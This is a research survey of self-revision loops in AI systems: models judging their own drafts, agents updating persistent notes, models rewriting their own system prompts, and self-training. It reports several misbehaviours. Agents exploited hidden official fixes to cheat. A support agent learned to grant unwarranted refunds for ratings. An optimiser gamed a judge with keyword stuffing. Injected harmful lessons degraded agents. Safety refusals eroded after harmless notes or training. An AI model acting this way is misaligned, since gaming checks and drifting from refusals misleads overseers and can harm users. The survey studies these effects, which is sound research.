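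The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3 percent of these good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4 percent. The difference was −5.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so there was no sign that models defended their own drafts. The four models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, were mid-tier because stronger models make too few mistakes on this test. The comparison is also rough, because rejection rates for outside models ranged from 8.8 to 43.6 percent depending on which model's drafts they judged. This range probably reflects how strict each judge was.

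Every edit in the main test was an improvement, so the experiment didn't measure how readily a model accepts a harmful edit, which matters more in a loop.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three AI agents write 117 research papers and score one another's. Codex gave every agent its lowest scores and Kimi Code gave every agent its highest, with averages 2.8 points apart, but Kimi Code did not rate its own papers above the others. Each agent also revised its own work for up to three rounds whenever it scored that work below a threshold. A lenient agent will therefore tend to stop revising early, whatever the quality of its work.

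A model reviewer's bias can also keep scores low. *LLM-REVal* (2025) put human-written papers that had received low scores from model reviewers through repeated revision and review. Scores generally rose, and a human check of 22 pairs was consistent with this. But some papers still scored poorly after the sixth round, and most of those were about limitations or risks. Human reviewers had judged such papers more favorably, and a conference had accepted several.

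### Copying the Mona Lisa

In July 2026 the startup TryAI gave four recent models a set of digital coloured pencils and had them copy the *Mona Lisa* and van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. According to IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026), the models could choose colours, set the pressure, draw, smudge and erase. They could also inspect the canvas at any time, compare it with the target and decide what to fix. TryAI scored the copies by structural similarity, which measures how closely two images match in local brightness, contrast and pattern.

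All eight copies ended below their best score. Gemini 3.6 Flash reviewed its Mona Lisa 22 times and scored highest around the fifth review. Its similarity score peaked at 0.449 and ended at 0.337, according to *Four AI Models Attempt to Draw the Mona Lisa and Other Artworks* (2026), a brief summary of the experiment. Claude Fable 5 reviewed its Mona Lisa 27 times, and its score barely changed after the fifth review.

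The eight-out-of-eight result is limited evidence of decline. If a drawing's score merely fluctuated over 22 reviews, the last score would be the highest only one time in 22, so nearly every long run would end below its peak. The size of the fall is better evidence. Gemini's score fell by a quarter from its peak, but that is only one run. Structural similarity is also only a proxy for quality, since a well-drawn face in slightly the wrong place can score worse than a blur in the right place.

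The models also decided when to stop. In an earlier, less formal test, Glaser's *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle* had models draw a pelican riding a bicycle, look at the result and revise it until they judged it finished. They stopped after four to six passes. Willison, in a post also called *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, reports that by its fourth pass Claude Opus 4.1 had added more spokes, a water bottle, a basket of fish, and a red line that made the pelican look more like a chicken.

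### Remedies

Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own feedback with feedback from InstructScore, a separate model that compares each translation with a human one. InstructScore marked the location, type and severity of each error but didn't supply corrections. Over five rounds, all three models' translations improved according to BLEURT, and the models showed much less bias than with self-feedback. GPT-4's sentence about the mice went from −11 to −1 on the human's scale in two revisions.

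This shows that the models could repair errors when given guidance on where to look, as Lee and colleagues found with checklists. It is less useful in practice, because anyone who already has a good human translation doesn't need the loop. BLEURT also compares translations with the human version, so feedback that steers a model towards that version will tend to raise the score.

Larger models did somewhat better. Llama-2-70B's bias stopped growing after the fifth round, while the bias of the 7B and 13B versions kept rising. But the 70B model still scored its own output too high, and a constant bias doesn't improve the revisions.

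Pan and colleagues' remedy, giving the author and judge different amounts of history, adds almost no overhead. Results from their offline judge suggest an even simpler remedy, which is to score every version in a new session. However, they didn't test this inside the loop, so the offline judge never influenced the essays. Its scores might also have inflated if the author had been revising to raise them. They also didn't test a different model as judge.

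A separate judge can still be exploited. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser repeatedly rewrote another model's prompt to raise a judge's scores. The judge favoured certain keywords, and the optimiser exploited this by changing the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of them. The judge also matched human labels on only 51.9 percent of the full set of 54 cases, compared with 80 percent of the 15 cases used to tune it.

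*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* used all three agents as reviewers for every paper. This reduces the effect of one reviewer's strictness, but not the effect of any preference all three share.

A model may judge revisions more reliably when it is asked more specific questions. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) used a model to check research reports against a list of criteria before and after revision. Two of the paper's authors agreed with at least 95 percent of the judgements they checked, for both original and revised reports. They checked only 30 criteria, all of which the model had marked as satisfied before revision and broken afterwards. The result therefore shows that the model rarely reported damage that hadn't occurred, but not how much damage it missed.

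Saving every version and keeping the one closest to the target would have recovered Gemini's best Mona Lisa, though TryAI tested no remedy. This works only if the score comes from outside the model. Xu and colleagues' loops kept a revision only when the model itself scored it higher, and after ten rounds the Yoruba translations were no better.

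## Agents that keep rewriting their own notes

An agent can also revise notes that it carries from one task to the next. It attempts a task, reflects on what happened, updates its notes and reads them before the next task. Reflexion stored a few reflections on repeated attempts at the same task, but newer systems build up lessons over hundreds of different tasks. If m(t) is the notes after t tasks and h(t) is the record of the agent's work on task t, then

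h(t+1) = attempt(task t+1, m(t))

m(t+1) = update(m(t), h(t+1))

The same model usually does the tasks and updates the notes. A wrong lesson in the notes can harm every later task until an update removes it. It can also introduce errors into later notes, because the model bases each update on the old notes and on work the lesson has already influenced.

### A rewrite that erased the notes

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives an example of notes that collapsed in a single step. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which the model rewrites all of its notes after each task. It was working through AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that it operates by writing code. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent that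 the agent scored without notes.

A single example can't show how often this happens. In the paper's main comparison, which used DeepSeek-V3.1, Dynamic Cheatsheet still scored 65.5 percent on AppWorld's standard test tasks, slightly above the agent without notes.

The proposed remedy, called ACE, stores the notes as separate entries, each with a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. One model call attempts the task, another extracts lessons, and a third writes only the new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the existing notes and removes near-duplicates. Since the model never rewrites all the notes at once, one bad output can't erase them.

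Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran ACE on AppWorld with these itemised updates and with full rewriting. Itemised updates raised accuracy from 67.3 to 76.2 percent, which is 8.9 of the 12.5 points that ACE gained. The comparison scored only the finished notes, so it doesn't show whether itemised notes stay useful as updates continue.

A store that preserves good notes can also preserve wrong ones. On FiNER, a test of labelling figures in financial reports, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7 percent without notes. With ACE, it scored 76.7 percent when it received the correct answer after each question, but 67.3 percent when it didn't. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B gained 1.7 and 3.9 points even without the correct answers.

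The researchers also had a model write deliberately harmful lessons. One harmful reflection in every five updates lowered accuracy on FiNER only from 78.3 to 76.1 percent, while one in every update lowered it to 66.7 percent. Occasional sabotage may do less harm than a mistake the model keeps making, because later lessons will contradict the sabotage but repeat the mistake.

### The frozen-notes test

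An agent's scores during an ordinary run can't show whether its notes are getting worse. Later tasks may be harder, and a longer prompt can lower accuracy whatever it contains. A better test is to save copies of the notes at several points, such as after 50, 100 and 200 updates, and run the same fixed tasks from each copy. The agent must not add anything to its notes during the test. If S(m) is the score on the fixed tasks with notes m, then

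drift between updates 50 and 200 = S(m(200)) − S(m(50))

The model and the tasks stay the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the notes. If the notes have grown, an experimenter also needs a control with irrelevant text of the same length, p(t):

effect of content = S(m(t)) − S(p(t))

effect of length = S(p(t)) − S(no notes)

The experimenter should also repeat the whole loop several times. Testing one saved copy of the notes repeatedly reduces the noise in its score but doesn't show how much the notes vary from run to run.

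Many studies only compare an agent with and without notes. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses "longitudinal" only for evaluations that cover a sequence of updates.

### Notes that help at first

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested notes at several points over up to 400 update steps. The main test used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where the solver infers a rule from a few examples. In one experiment, each model worked as a coding agent with full control over its notes, including the right to delete them. The table shows each model's accuracy in that experiment.

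| Model | No notes | Highest score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

As with the *Mona Lisa* copies, the fall from the highest score overstates the decline. At its peak, GPT-5.5 solved only one more of the 50 test puzzles than it had without notes. The more informative comparison, in the final column, is with the score without notes. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished 10 points below that score, while Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above it.

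Ten repeated runs with GPT-5.4 produced less dramatic results. When the model updated its notes after every puzzle, it averaged 51.8 percent after 100 steps, 41.0 after 200 and 43.2 after 400, compared with 38.6 percent without notes. When it processed 32 puzzles at a time, it averaged 56.2, 50.4 and 59.0 percent, with no lasting decline. Fewer, larger updates may help the model see which puzzles belong together.

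In the paper, GPT-5.4 was retested on 19 puzzles it had solved without notes. After it repeatedly updated its notes from the correct solutions to those puzzles, it solved only about 54 percent of them. (The abstract mistakenly gives 54 percent as the failure rate.) The starting rate of 100 percent is inflated because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved.

A follow-up on 33 puzzles gives better evidence. Over ten runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5 percent without notes, 55.1 percent after one pass through the solutions and 38.5 percent after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the 16.6-point drop between the first and tenth passes, so repeated updating probably hurt performance.

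Zhang, Lin and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do in each update. The table shows accuracy after 400 steps, with an update after every puzzle.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and edit entries | 43.2% |
| Add entries only | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries | 64.0% |
| Add entries only, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions instead of writing lessons | 76.6% |

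Forbidding edits while still allowing deletions raised accuracy by about 21 points, which supports the case for itemised updates. Hiding the old notes from the model had a similar effect, so errors also seem to spread when the model reads old lessons while writing new ones. The researchers give no margins of error for the three restricted versions, so the ranking of these versions is uncertain. Hiding the old notes is impractical because the model can't avoid duplicates and the stored notes soon become too long to fit in the prompt.

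The raw solutions were the clearest case of stability, with no decline over the 400 steps. Raw records also did best in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, where GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 51.6 percent of the time without notes, 75.3 percent with ACE's notes and 91.1 percent with full records of earlier tasks. ACE's notes helped, but they had lost some of what the records contained. The drawback of raw records is that they keep growing.

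A single entry in an agent's notes can measurably hurt its performance. In a simulated online shop, one lesson led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying the product, and deleting that lesson raised the success rate.

To check whether long prompts could explain the decline, the researchers padded the prompt with unsolved puzzles. Lengthening it from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.5's score by 2.2 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.6. But this doesn't measure the effect of the first 99,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 28.2 percent with the 99,000-token prompt, compared with 38.6 percent without notes in the main experiment. If the two set-ups were otherwise alike, length alone lowered its score by about 10 points. The comparison of restricted updates is therefore better evidence than the padding test that the notes themselves hurt performance.

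### Refusals after harmless work

Even notes that contain only lessons from ordinary work can change an agent's willingness to carry out harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that accumulated notes, tools or workflows.

In one experiment, Qwen3-Coder-480B fixed real software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies. With those strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the model to treat the notes as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9 percent.

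In the workflow test, a system built on Qwen2.5-72B redesigned its own sequence of steps to do better on coding problems, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The new workflow wrote three solutions and combined them, and the combining step tended to favour the most detailed one, even when the details made it more harmful. In the tool test, eight models wrote a program for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. They acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average, but this isn't a before-and-after comparison.

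Shao and colleagues also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the logs from rounds 50 to 60, the agent grants an unreasonable refund, receives a high rating and concludes that refunds lead to high ratings. This one lesson may have ended the long period of stability, but the size of the change is uncertain because there was only one run and each test used ten queries.

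*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used more models and a control for prompt length. Seven models stored lessons only from harmless tasks, and the researchers reran a fixed set of harmful tasks every 10 or 20 updates. The table shows the share of 100 harmful web-browsing requests that each of five models carried out. The last column shows the control, in which longer instructions replaced the notes.

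| Model | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The notes' content raised GPT-4o's rate by 13 points and their length raised it by 1 point, according to the equations above. The researchers suggest that lessons about how to complete tasks make the models more inclined to act than to refuse.

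Most of the rise came early and the rates then levelled off, which looks more like a single shift than the compounding drift the paper describes. The agent retrieved three lessons for each task, so after the first few updates its prompt always contained about the same number of lessons. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B made more than 800 updates, and its rate on a set of 657 test cases rose only from about 52 to just over 55 percent, an increase of roughly 20 cases.

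Part of the increase comes from agents becoming more competent. Annotators examined cases where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In a household simulation, 18 to 39 percent of these cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the notes helped the agent format its plan correctly. The agent had looked safer than it was because it had failed at those tasks before.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding notes about harmful requests that the agent had refused. These notes kept GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour down, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.

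### Forty tasks without a reset

Some agents carry over their whole working session from one task to the next, including the conversation and any files they have made. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) compared the same tasks in separate sessions and in one continuous session. It used up to 20 tasks in a row from GAIA2, which simulates a phone assistant, and up to 40 from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software issues. The table shows the results for the software issues, with three runs per task.

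| Model | Average, separate | Average, continuous | Solved in all three runs, separate | Solved in all three runs, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | 53.6% | 44.5% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% | 44.3% | 41.2% | 30.5% |

GPT-5.4's average barely changed, but the number of issues it solved in all three runs fell sharply. Its successes had become less predictable, which an average over runs would not show. Reliability, measured by success in all three runs, fell in eight of the nine comparisons across models and sets of tasks.

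Saved files had much the same effect as notes. In one phone-assistant session, an agent wrote a contact-fetching script that stopped after 130 records, then reused it in later tasks without checking that limit. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2 percent of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit and 86.7 percent with scripts that checked they had retrieved everything. The runs covered different tasks and models, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

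Agents can also carry over ways to cheat. In a pilot run with a faulty set-up, agents discovered that the hidden project history contained the official fixes. By the third task they were solving everything. The same agents never did this in separate sessions, where each reset erased what they had discovered.

The losses do not look like drift that builds up steadily. On the phone-assistant tasks, Froger and colleagues found no clear link between a task's position in the session and the change in its score. But they did not freeze the notes for this test. Each task also had a fixed place in the order, so the content and length of the history changed together, and they say they did not separate the causes.

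With room for a million tokens, the agents kept almost the entire session, and all three models did worse on the software issues than when they had to summarise it. DeepSeek v4 Pro's loss grew to 15.1 points. The raw records that worked well on the puzzles were solved examples of similar problems, while these were up to 900,000 tokens of work on earlier issues, much of it irrelevant to the next one.

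The researchers then trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, to work in continuous sessions. Each training example began with about 100,000 tokens of earlier work, followed by six new tasks. The reward for each task also depended on how well the model did on the later ones. Training used only phone-assistant tasks, but it also improved the model's software work. In continuous sessions, its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 25.6 to 42.0 percent, compared with 24.4 percent after training on the same phone tasks in isolation. The model trained in continuous sessions also ran more than twice as many tests per issue.

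Most of that gain came from training the model to work with a long history. When each training example contained the earlier work but only one new task, the model scored 41.3 percent. Training on six tasks in a row added less than a percentage point, but it reduced output tokens by 21 to 41 percent across the three sets of tasks.

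## Models that rewrite their own system prompt

An agent's notes supplement its instructions. In a different kind of loop, the model rewrites the instructions themselves.

A furniture shop might use a system prompt to tell a model to be polite, recommend only items in stock and refer complaints to staff. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting it restores the original behaviour. Stroganov had six models write their own system prompts to see whether they would settle on a version and what would happen to the values they wrote into it.

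### The loop and its three goals

Every run began with an empty system prompt, called level 0. In each cycle, the model read the current prompt and a handover message from the previous cycle, then drafted a new prompt. It tested the draft by starting conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft as its system prompt. After evaluating the results, it could discard the draft, commit it as the next level, or declare convergence, which ended the run.

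The same model wrote the drafts, chose the test questions and judged the answers, so it had no outside feedback and could easily overrate its own revisions. While revising, it ran under a separate prompt that described the task, and it used a tool to fetch the prompt it had written. A bad revision may therefore have affected the test conversations more than it affected the next round of revising. Bad revisions could be harder to recover from if each new prompt also governed the reviser.

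The runs differed in the goal they gave the model:

- *Freedom.* The model has no assigned goal and may do whatever it likes with the tools, including nothing.
- *Happiness.* The model's task is to make itself happier, by its own definition.
- *Improvement.* The model's task is to create "a better version of yourself", and it decides what "better" means.

All three sets of instructions presented stopping as acceptable. Stroganov ran each model three times with each goal, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. Each run was limited to 20 levels, except for one GPT-4o run in improvement mode, which Stroganov extended to level 101.

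### Which models stopped

The models declared convergence in 31 of the 54 runs. The table shows how many runs converged for each goal, the share of drafts the model did not commit, and the average number of test conversations per cycle.

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Total | Drafts rejected | Tests per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 14.1 |
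| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 2.8 |

Claude Opus 4.5 stopped by level 3 in eight of its nine runs. GPT-4o stopped once, at level 2, and was still revising at level 101 in its longest run.

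Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model and less on the goal. This fits the Claude models and GPT-4o, whose results barely varied with the goal. It fits Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 less well, since both always stopped in freedom mode and rarely or never in improvement mode. Across the 54 runs, the model accounts for about half of the variance in whether a run converged, the goal for about 15 percent, and particular combinations of model and goal for another 21 percent.

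With only three runs per combination, a single cell of the table is weak evidence. A model that converged in only 37 percent of runs would still converge in all three about one time in twenty. The Claude models' nine out of nine is stronger evidence, because even models that converged in 72 percent of runs would match it only about one time in twenty. Grok-4's zero in improvement mode is also less certain, because a technical limit on context ended all three runs at level 18 or 19.

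Companies also add settings and instructions to their models that outside researchers can't see. The tendency to stop could come partly from these, so it is a trait of the service Stroganov tested and not necessarily of the model's weights.

The two models that always stopped also rejected the most drafts. This link is partly a matter of definition, because a model that tests a draft, finds no benefit and declares convergence has rejected that draft. Gemini-3 Pro, the clearest exception, rejected about 14 drafts per run, twice as many as Claude Opus 4.5, but seldom stopped. Being critical of drafts can therefore also prolong a search.

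The models also tested their drafts in very different ways. In one four-turn conversation, GPT-4o asked a copy of itself how its day was going, what brought it joy, how it handled challenges, and whether it balanced mindfulness with playfulness. None of the questions followed up on an answer. In another four-turn conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 asked its copy what it would change about its prompt. The copy criticised the prompt for repeating the word "sycophancy". Claude Opus pointed out that the word did not appear in the prompt, and the copy admitted making the criticism up.

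But better testing did not always lead to stopping. In improvement mode, Grok-4 reused earlier questions 37 times, far more than any other model, to check that new versions hadn't lost earlier gains, but it never converged.

### How the other runs kept going

Stroganov measured how much the wording changed by dividing the number of distinct words that two successive prompts shared by the number that appeared in either. The result is 1 if the prompts use the same words and 0 if they share none. The runs that did not converge had very different scores, and their prompts kept changing in different ways.

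In improvement mode, GPT-4o's prompts stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of the long run, but about 30 percent of the distinct words were new at each level. Its overlap scores were usually around 0.5. In a typical revision, from level 49 to level 50, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded".

In improvement mode, Grok-4 kept adding topics such as sustainability, privacy and mental health to a prompt that otherwise barely changed. In one run, the prompt grew from 78 to 212 words. In another, the only change from level 17 to level 18 was the addition of "health literacy" to a list, which Grok-4 described as "a genuine step forward". The overlap score for that revision rounded to 1.00, so a stopping rule based on small changes in wording would have ended the run, but Grok-4 did not stop.

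In happiness mode, GPT-5.1 kept giving itself permission to feel glad, to like how it works and to relax into its constraints. Its prompts grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800. One run that continued to the 20-level limit ended with a prompt that included the sentence "You are allowed to stop there without second-guessing."

Gemini-3 Pro replaced its whole persona. In one happiness run, it became the Gardener at levels 5, 11, 15 and 20 and the Weaver at levels 10, 14 and 19, with other personas in between. Each persona began by criticizing the previous one. The Gardener called the Weaver's tapestry dead because it could not grow, and a later persona called the Gardener too burdened by responsibility. This resembles a cyclic attractor, but the order varied and the wording was mostly new each time, with overlap scores usually between 0.19 and 0.35.

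### A blind comparison of old and new prompts

The wording of a system prompt matters only if it changes what the model does. To test whether it did, Stroganov took revisions that the models had committed in improvement mode and reused the questions the models had written to test those revisions. The same model answered each question under the old prompt (the parent) and again under the new one (the successor).

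The model then judged which answer was better, without being told which prompt had produced each one. It judged each pair in both orders, because language models often favour an answer for its position. If it chose the same answer both times, the prompt that produced that answer won. If its choice changed with the order, Stroganov counted the answers as indistinguishable. The audit left out Gemini-3 Pro, which was no longer available.

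| Model | Comparisons | Successor better | Parent better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

For these results, the model judged with its parent prompt in place. A second round of judging, without any self-written prompt, gave results in the same direction for every model.

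GPT-4o's 20 comparisons ran from its first revision to level 96, and none produced a consistent winner. That fits with churn, but it is also strange, because a judge guessing at random would still choose the same answer in both orders about half the time. GPT-4o never did, so it was choosing by position every time. A judge with such a strong position bias might also miss real differences. Stroganov reports no check with answers of clearly different quality, so part of the result may reflect GPT-4o's judging and not its revisions.

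Each comparison also covered only one revision, so the audit could have missed small changes that add up. Comparing answers from level 1 with answers from level 100 would test for this.

For GPT-5.1, the parent won 8 to 3. The judge often preferred the parent's answers because they were shorter and more focused, which fits how long the later prompts became. But if both prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23 percent of the time, so the evidence that GPT-5.1 made itself worse is suggestive at best. The evidence that its revisions didn't reliably help is stronger, since only 3 of 18 comparisons favoured them.

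Most of the Claude models' wins came at the first revision, where the comparison was between a self-written prompt and no prompt. Across all five models, the first self-written prompt won 9 of these 16 comparisons and lost 5, so having one was not a clear advantage.

None of the models allowed for chance in their own tests. At the temperature Stroganov used, a model's answers to the same question under the same prompt can vary in quality. Stroganov searched 631 evaluation notes, commit explanations and declarations of convergence from improvement mode and found no suggestion that an apparent difference might be noise. None of the models repeated a test to check.

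Comparing only one answer from each version of the prompt can keep a loop going indefinitely. If a revision has no effect, the new answer will still look better about half the time, so in 20 such cycles the model would accept about ten useless revisions. GPT-4o's tests were weaker still, because in improvement mode it never put the same question to two versions in the same cycle.

### Good judgement or low effort

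A model that stops after two revisions may have recognised that further changes would not help, or it may have done less work. The records show no sign of low effort. Claude Opus 4.5 held an average of 53 test conversations per run, compared with 38 for GPT-5.1 and 49 for GPT-4o, excluding GPT-4o's extended run. Opus 4.5 used these conversations to test a few versions instead of twenty. In one freedom run, it stopped after 19 test scenarios had revealed no clear failure.

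The audit slightly supports the models' decision to stop revising. After their first revisions, the two Claude models made only three more in improvement mode. Stroganov tested these with six comparisons. Two favoured the new prompt, two favoured the old one, and in two the prompts were indistinguishable. There was no sign that the models had cut short a steady improvement, but six comparisons could easily miss one.

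A third explanation is that training has made the Claude models reluctant to change themselves, which would make them stop early whether or not the prompt was good. To distinguish reluctance from judgement, an experimenter could start the loop with a prompt that contains a serious fault and see whether the model fixes it before stopping. The experimenter could also make the model continue for 20 levels and compare the results with the version at which it first stopped.

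Early stopping, whatever its cause, limits the damage a loop can do, but it also makes a model's stability hard to assess. Claude Opus 4.5 never went beyond level 10, so nobody knows how its prompts would look after a hundred revisions.

Claude also helped write the paper, which Stroganov discloses as a possible source of bias, and Claude models did much of the prompt classification. Claude's involvement matters more for the paper's interpretation of early stopping and its results on values than for the convergence counts, which come directly from the logs.

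### Stated values and actual behaviour

Stroganov had Claude Sonnet 4.5 split the first and last prompts of every run into individual statements and name the value behind each one. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of the nine runs for every model. Helpfulness fell just short of that threshold because it appeared in only four of GPT-4o's runs. The three shared values were usually present from the first revision.

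A separate analysis tracked four groups of keywords (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) through every level. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one group was present at one level and absent from the next. The two findings are compatible because the first covers only the beginning and end of each run, and honesty is the only value on both lists.

The keyword counts also measure values crudely. The stem "assist" counts towards helpfulness, so a prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" counts as mentioning helpfulness, and deleting the word "assistant" can count as dropping it. The stem "harm", which counts towards safety, also matches "harmony". In one happiness run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The analysis records this as a loss of two values, helpfulness and uncertainty, although Claude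 Sonnet found no loss of ability in its own tests.

The persistence of honesty is limited evidence that models preserve values when they rewrite their own prompts, because the same unchanged weights wrote every version, and a model trained to value honesty can restore it whenever it goes missing. Stroganov found some evidence for this by asking five of the models about their values with no system prompt. Each model's final prompts overlapped more with its own answers than with the other models' answers, although the differences were small (0.03 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). A harder test would start from a prompt with an unusual value that the model wouldn't supply by itself, then count how many revisions that value survives.

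Other parts of the prompts changed more, in ways that a list of shared values would not reveal. In one of GPT-4o's happiness runs, an early prompt noted that as an AI it does not experience emotions as humans do. By level 10 the prompts no longer mentioned being an AI, and the last ones opened with "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy". On average across the models, 99 percent of prompts in improvement mode mentioned the user, compared with 31 percent in happiness mode.

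Stroganov also searched the 134 prompts from freedom mode for words related to domination, manipulation and deception, and found none. This is mildly encouraging, but all of these results describe the text of the prompts, and a model could keep "honesty" in its prompt for a hundred levels while its answers become less honest. To test for this, an experimenter could run the frozen-notes test on saved prompts, with tempting situations as the fixed tasks.

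### Other experiments with editable self-descriptions

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, did measure behaviour, to test whether restoring an agent's original self-description also restores its original behaviour. The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, and its original description told it to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description that called for concise, decisive answers. The agent then built up memories through interactions with users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

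Another model, gpt-4.1, scored how decisive the agent was on five tasks, such as whether to roll out a security patch with incomplete information. The average was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the edited description and memories, and 5.4 after the original description returned. The share of the shift that remained was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

or about two-thirds. Anyone who compared only the text of the self-description would have seen a complete recovery.

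The experiment lacks an important control, an agent that kept its original description throughout. That agent might also have become more decisive after meeting users who rewarded decisiveness, so we can't tell how much of the lasting change came from the edited description. Also, the experimenter, not the agent, made the edit, and five tasks are very few.

In *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), agents edited their own descriptions. Twenty-five agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 competed for water in a simulated desert. Each had a fixed original profile, with values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a second copy that it could revise when it had gathered enough important memories. The simulation also saved each current profile at regular intervals, so the record did not depend on when an agent chose to revise it.

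Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. About a quarter concerned self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." But in a separate study with shorter runs, only 8 of 75 agents changed their profiles. Many agents also died before they could reflect. In the runs that Ng and colleagues report in most detail, 3 of 25 agents survived when water was most plentiful and none in the two harsher settings.

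Counting changes was misleading here too, because it could make ruthless agents appear to have become kinder. In one run, the seven agents with ruthless personalities gained nine boundaries between them, but after Ng and colleagues merged near-duplicates and classified the rest, the net gain in boundaries that protected others was one. The simulation did not force agents to respect their own boundaries, so the researchers could have compared the stated boundaries with the agents' actions, but they report results only for the stated boundaries. The reflection prompt also showed each agent its original and current profiles side by side, which may have suggested that it should have changed.

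In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B revise its work on 189 coding, mathematics and truthfulness tasks for up to 20 cycles. Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical properties of the outputs, so it does not measure goals. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 for the three kinds of task, below a warning threshold of 0.44.

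This index can rise when the model corrects a wrong answer, because the correction changes the answer's meaning. It could stay low if the model's aim changed but its wording stayed similar. Sahoo and colleagues also give two different convergence rates, 27.5 percent and 91.5 percent of tasks, for the same count of 173 of 189.

### When self-modification changes the weights

A model that trains on its own output also changes the process that writes the next version, so its original values may not reappear.

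Shao and colleagues tested this by having models invent coding problems and learn by solving them. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps and checked the models' responses to a fixed set of harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses fell gradually in both, although the training involved only code. As with the agents that kept notes, some of the change may come from the models becoming more competent.

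*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar decline in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models under two methods of self-training. The models refused 96 to 99 percent of harmful requests at first and about 70 to 75 percent after 500 steps. The refusal rate fell by 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps, then levelled off. The paper predicts further collapse with longer training, but the levelling off makes its evidence for that weak. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a shift towards self-serving behaviour in agents that learn from their own experience or imitate one another.

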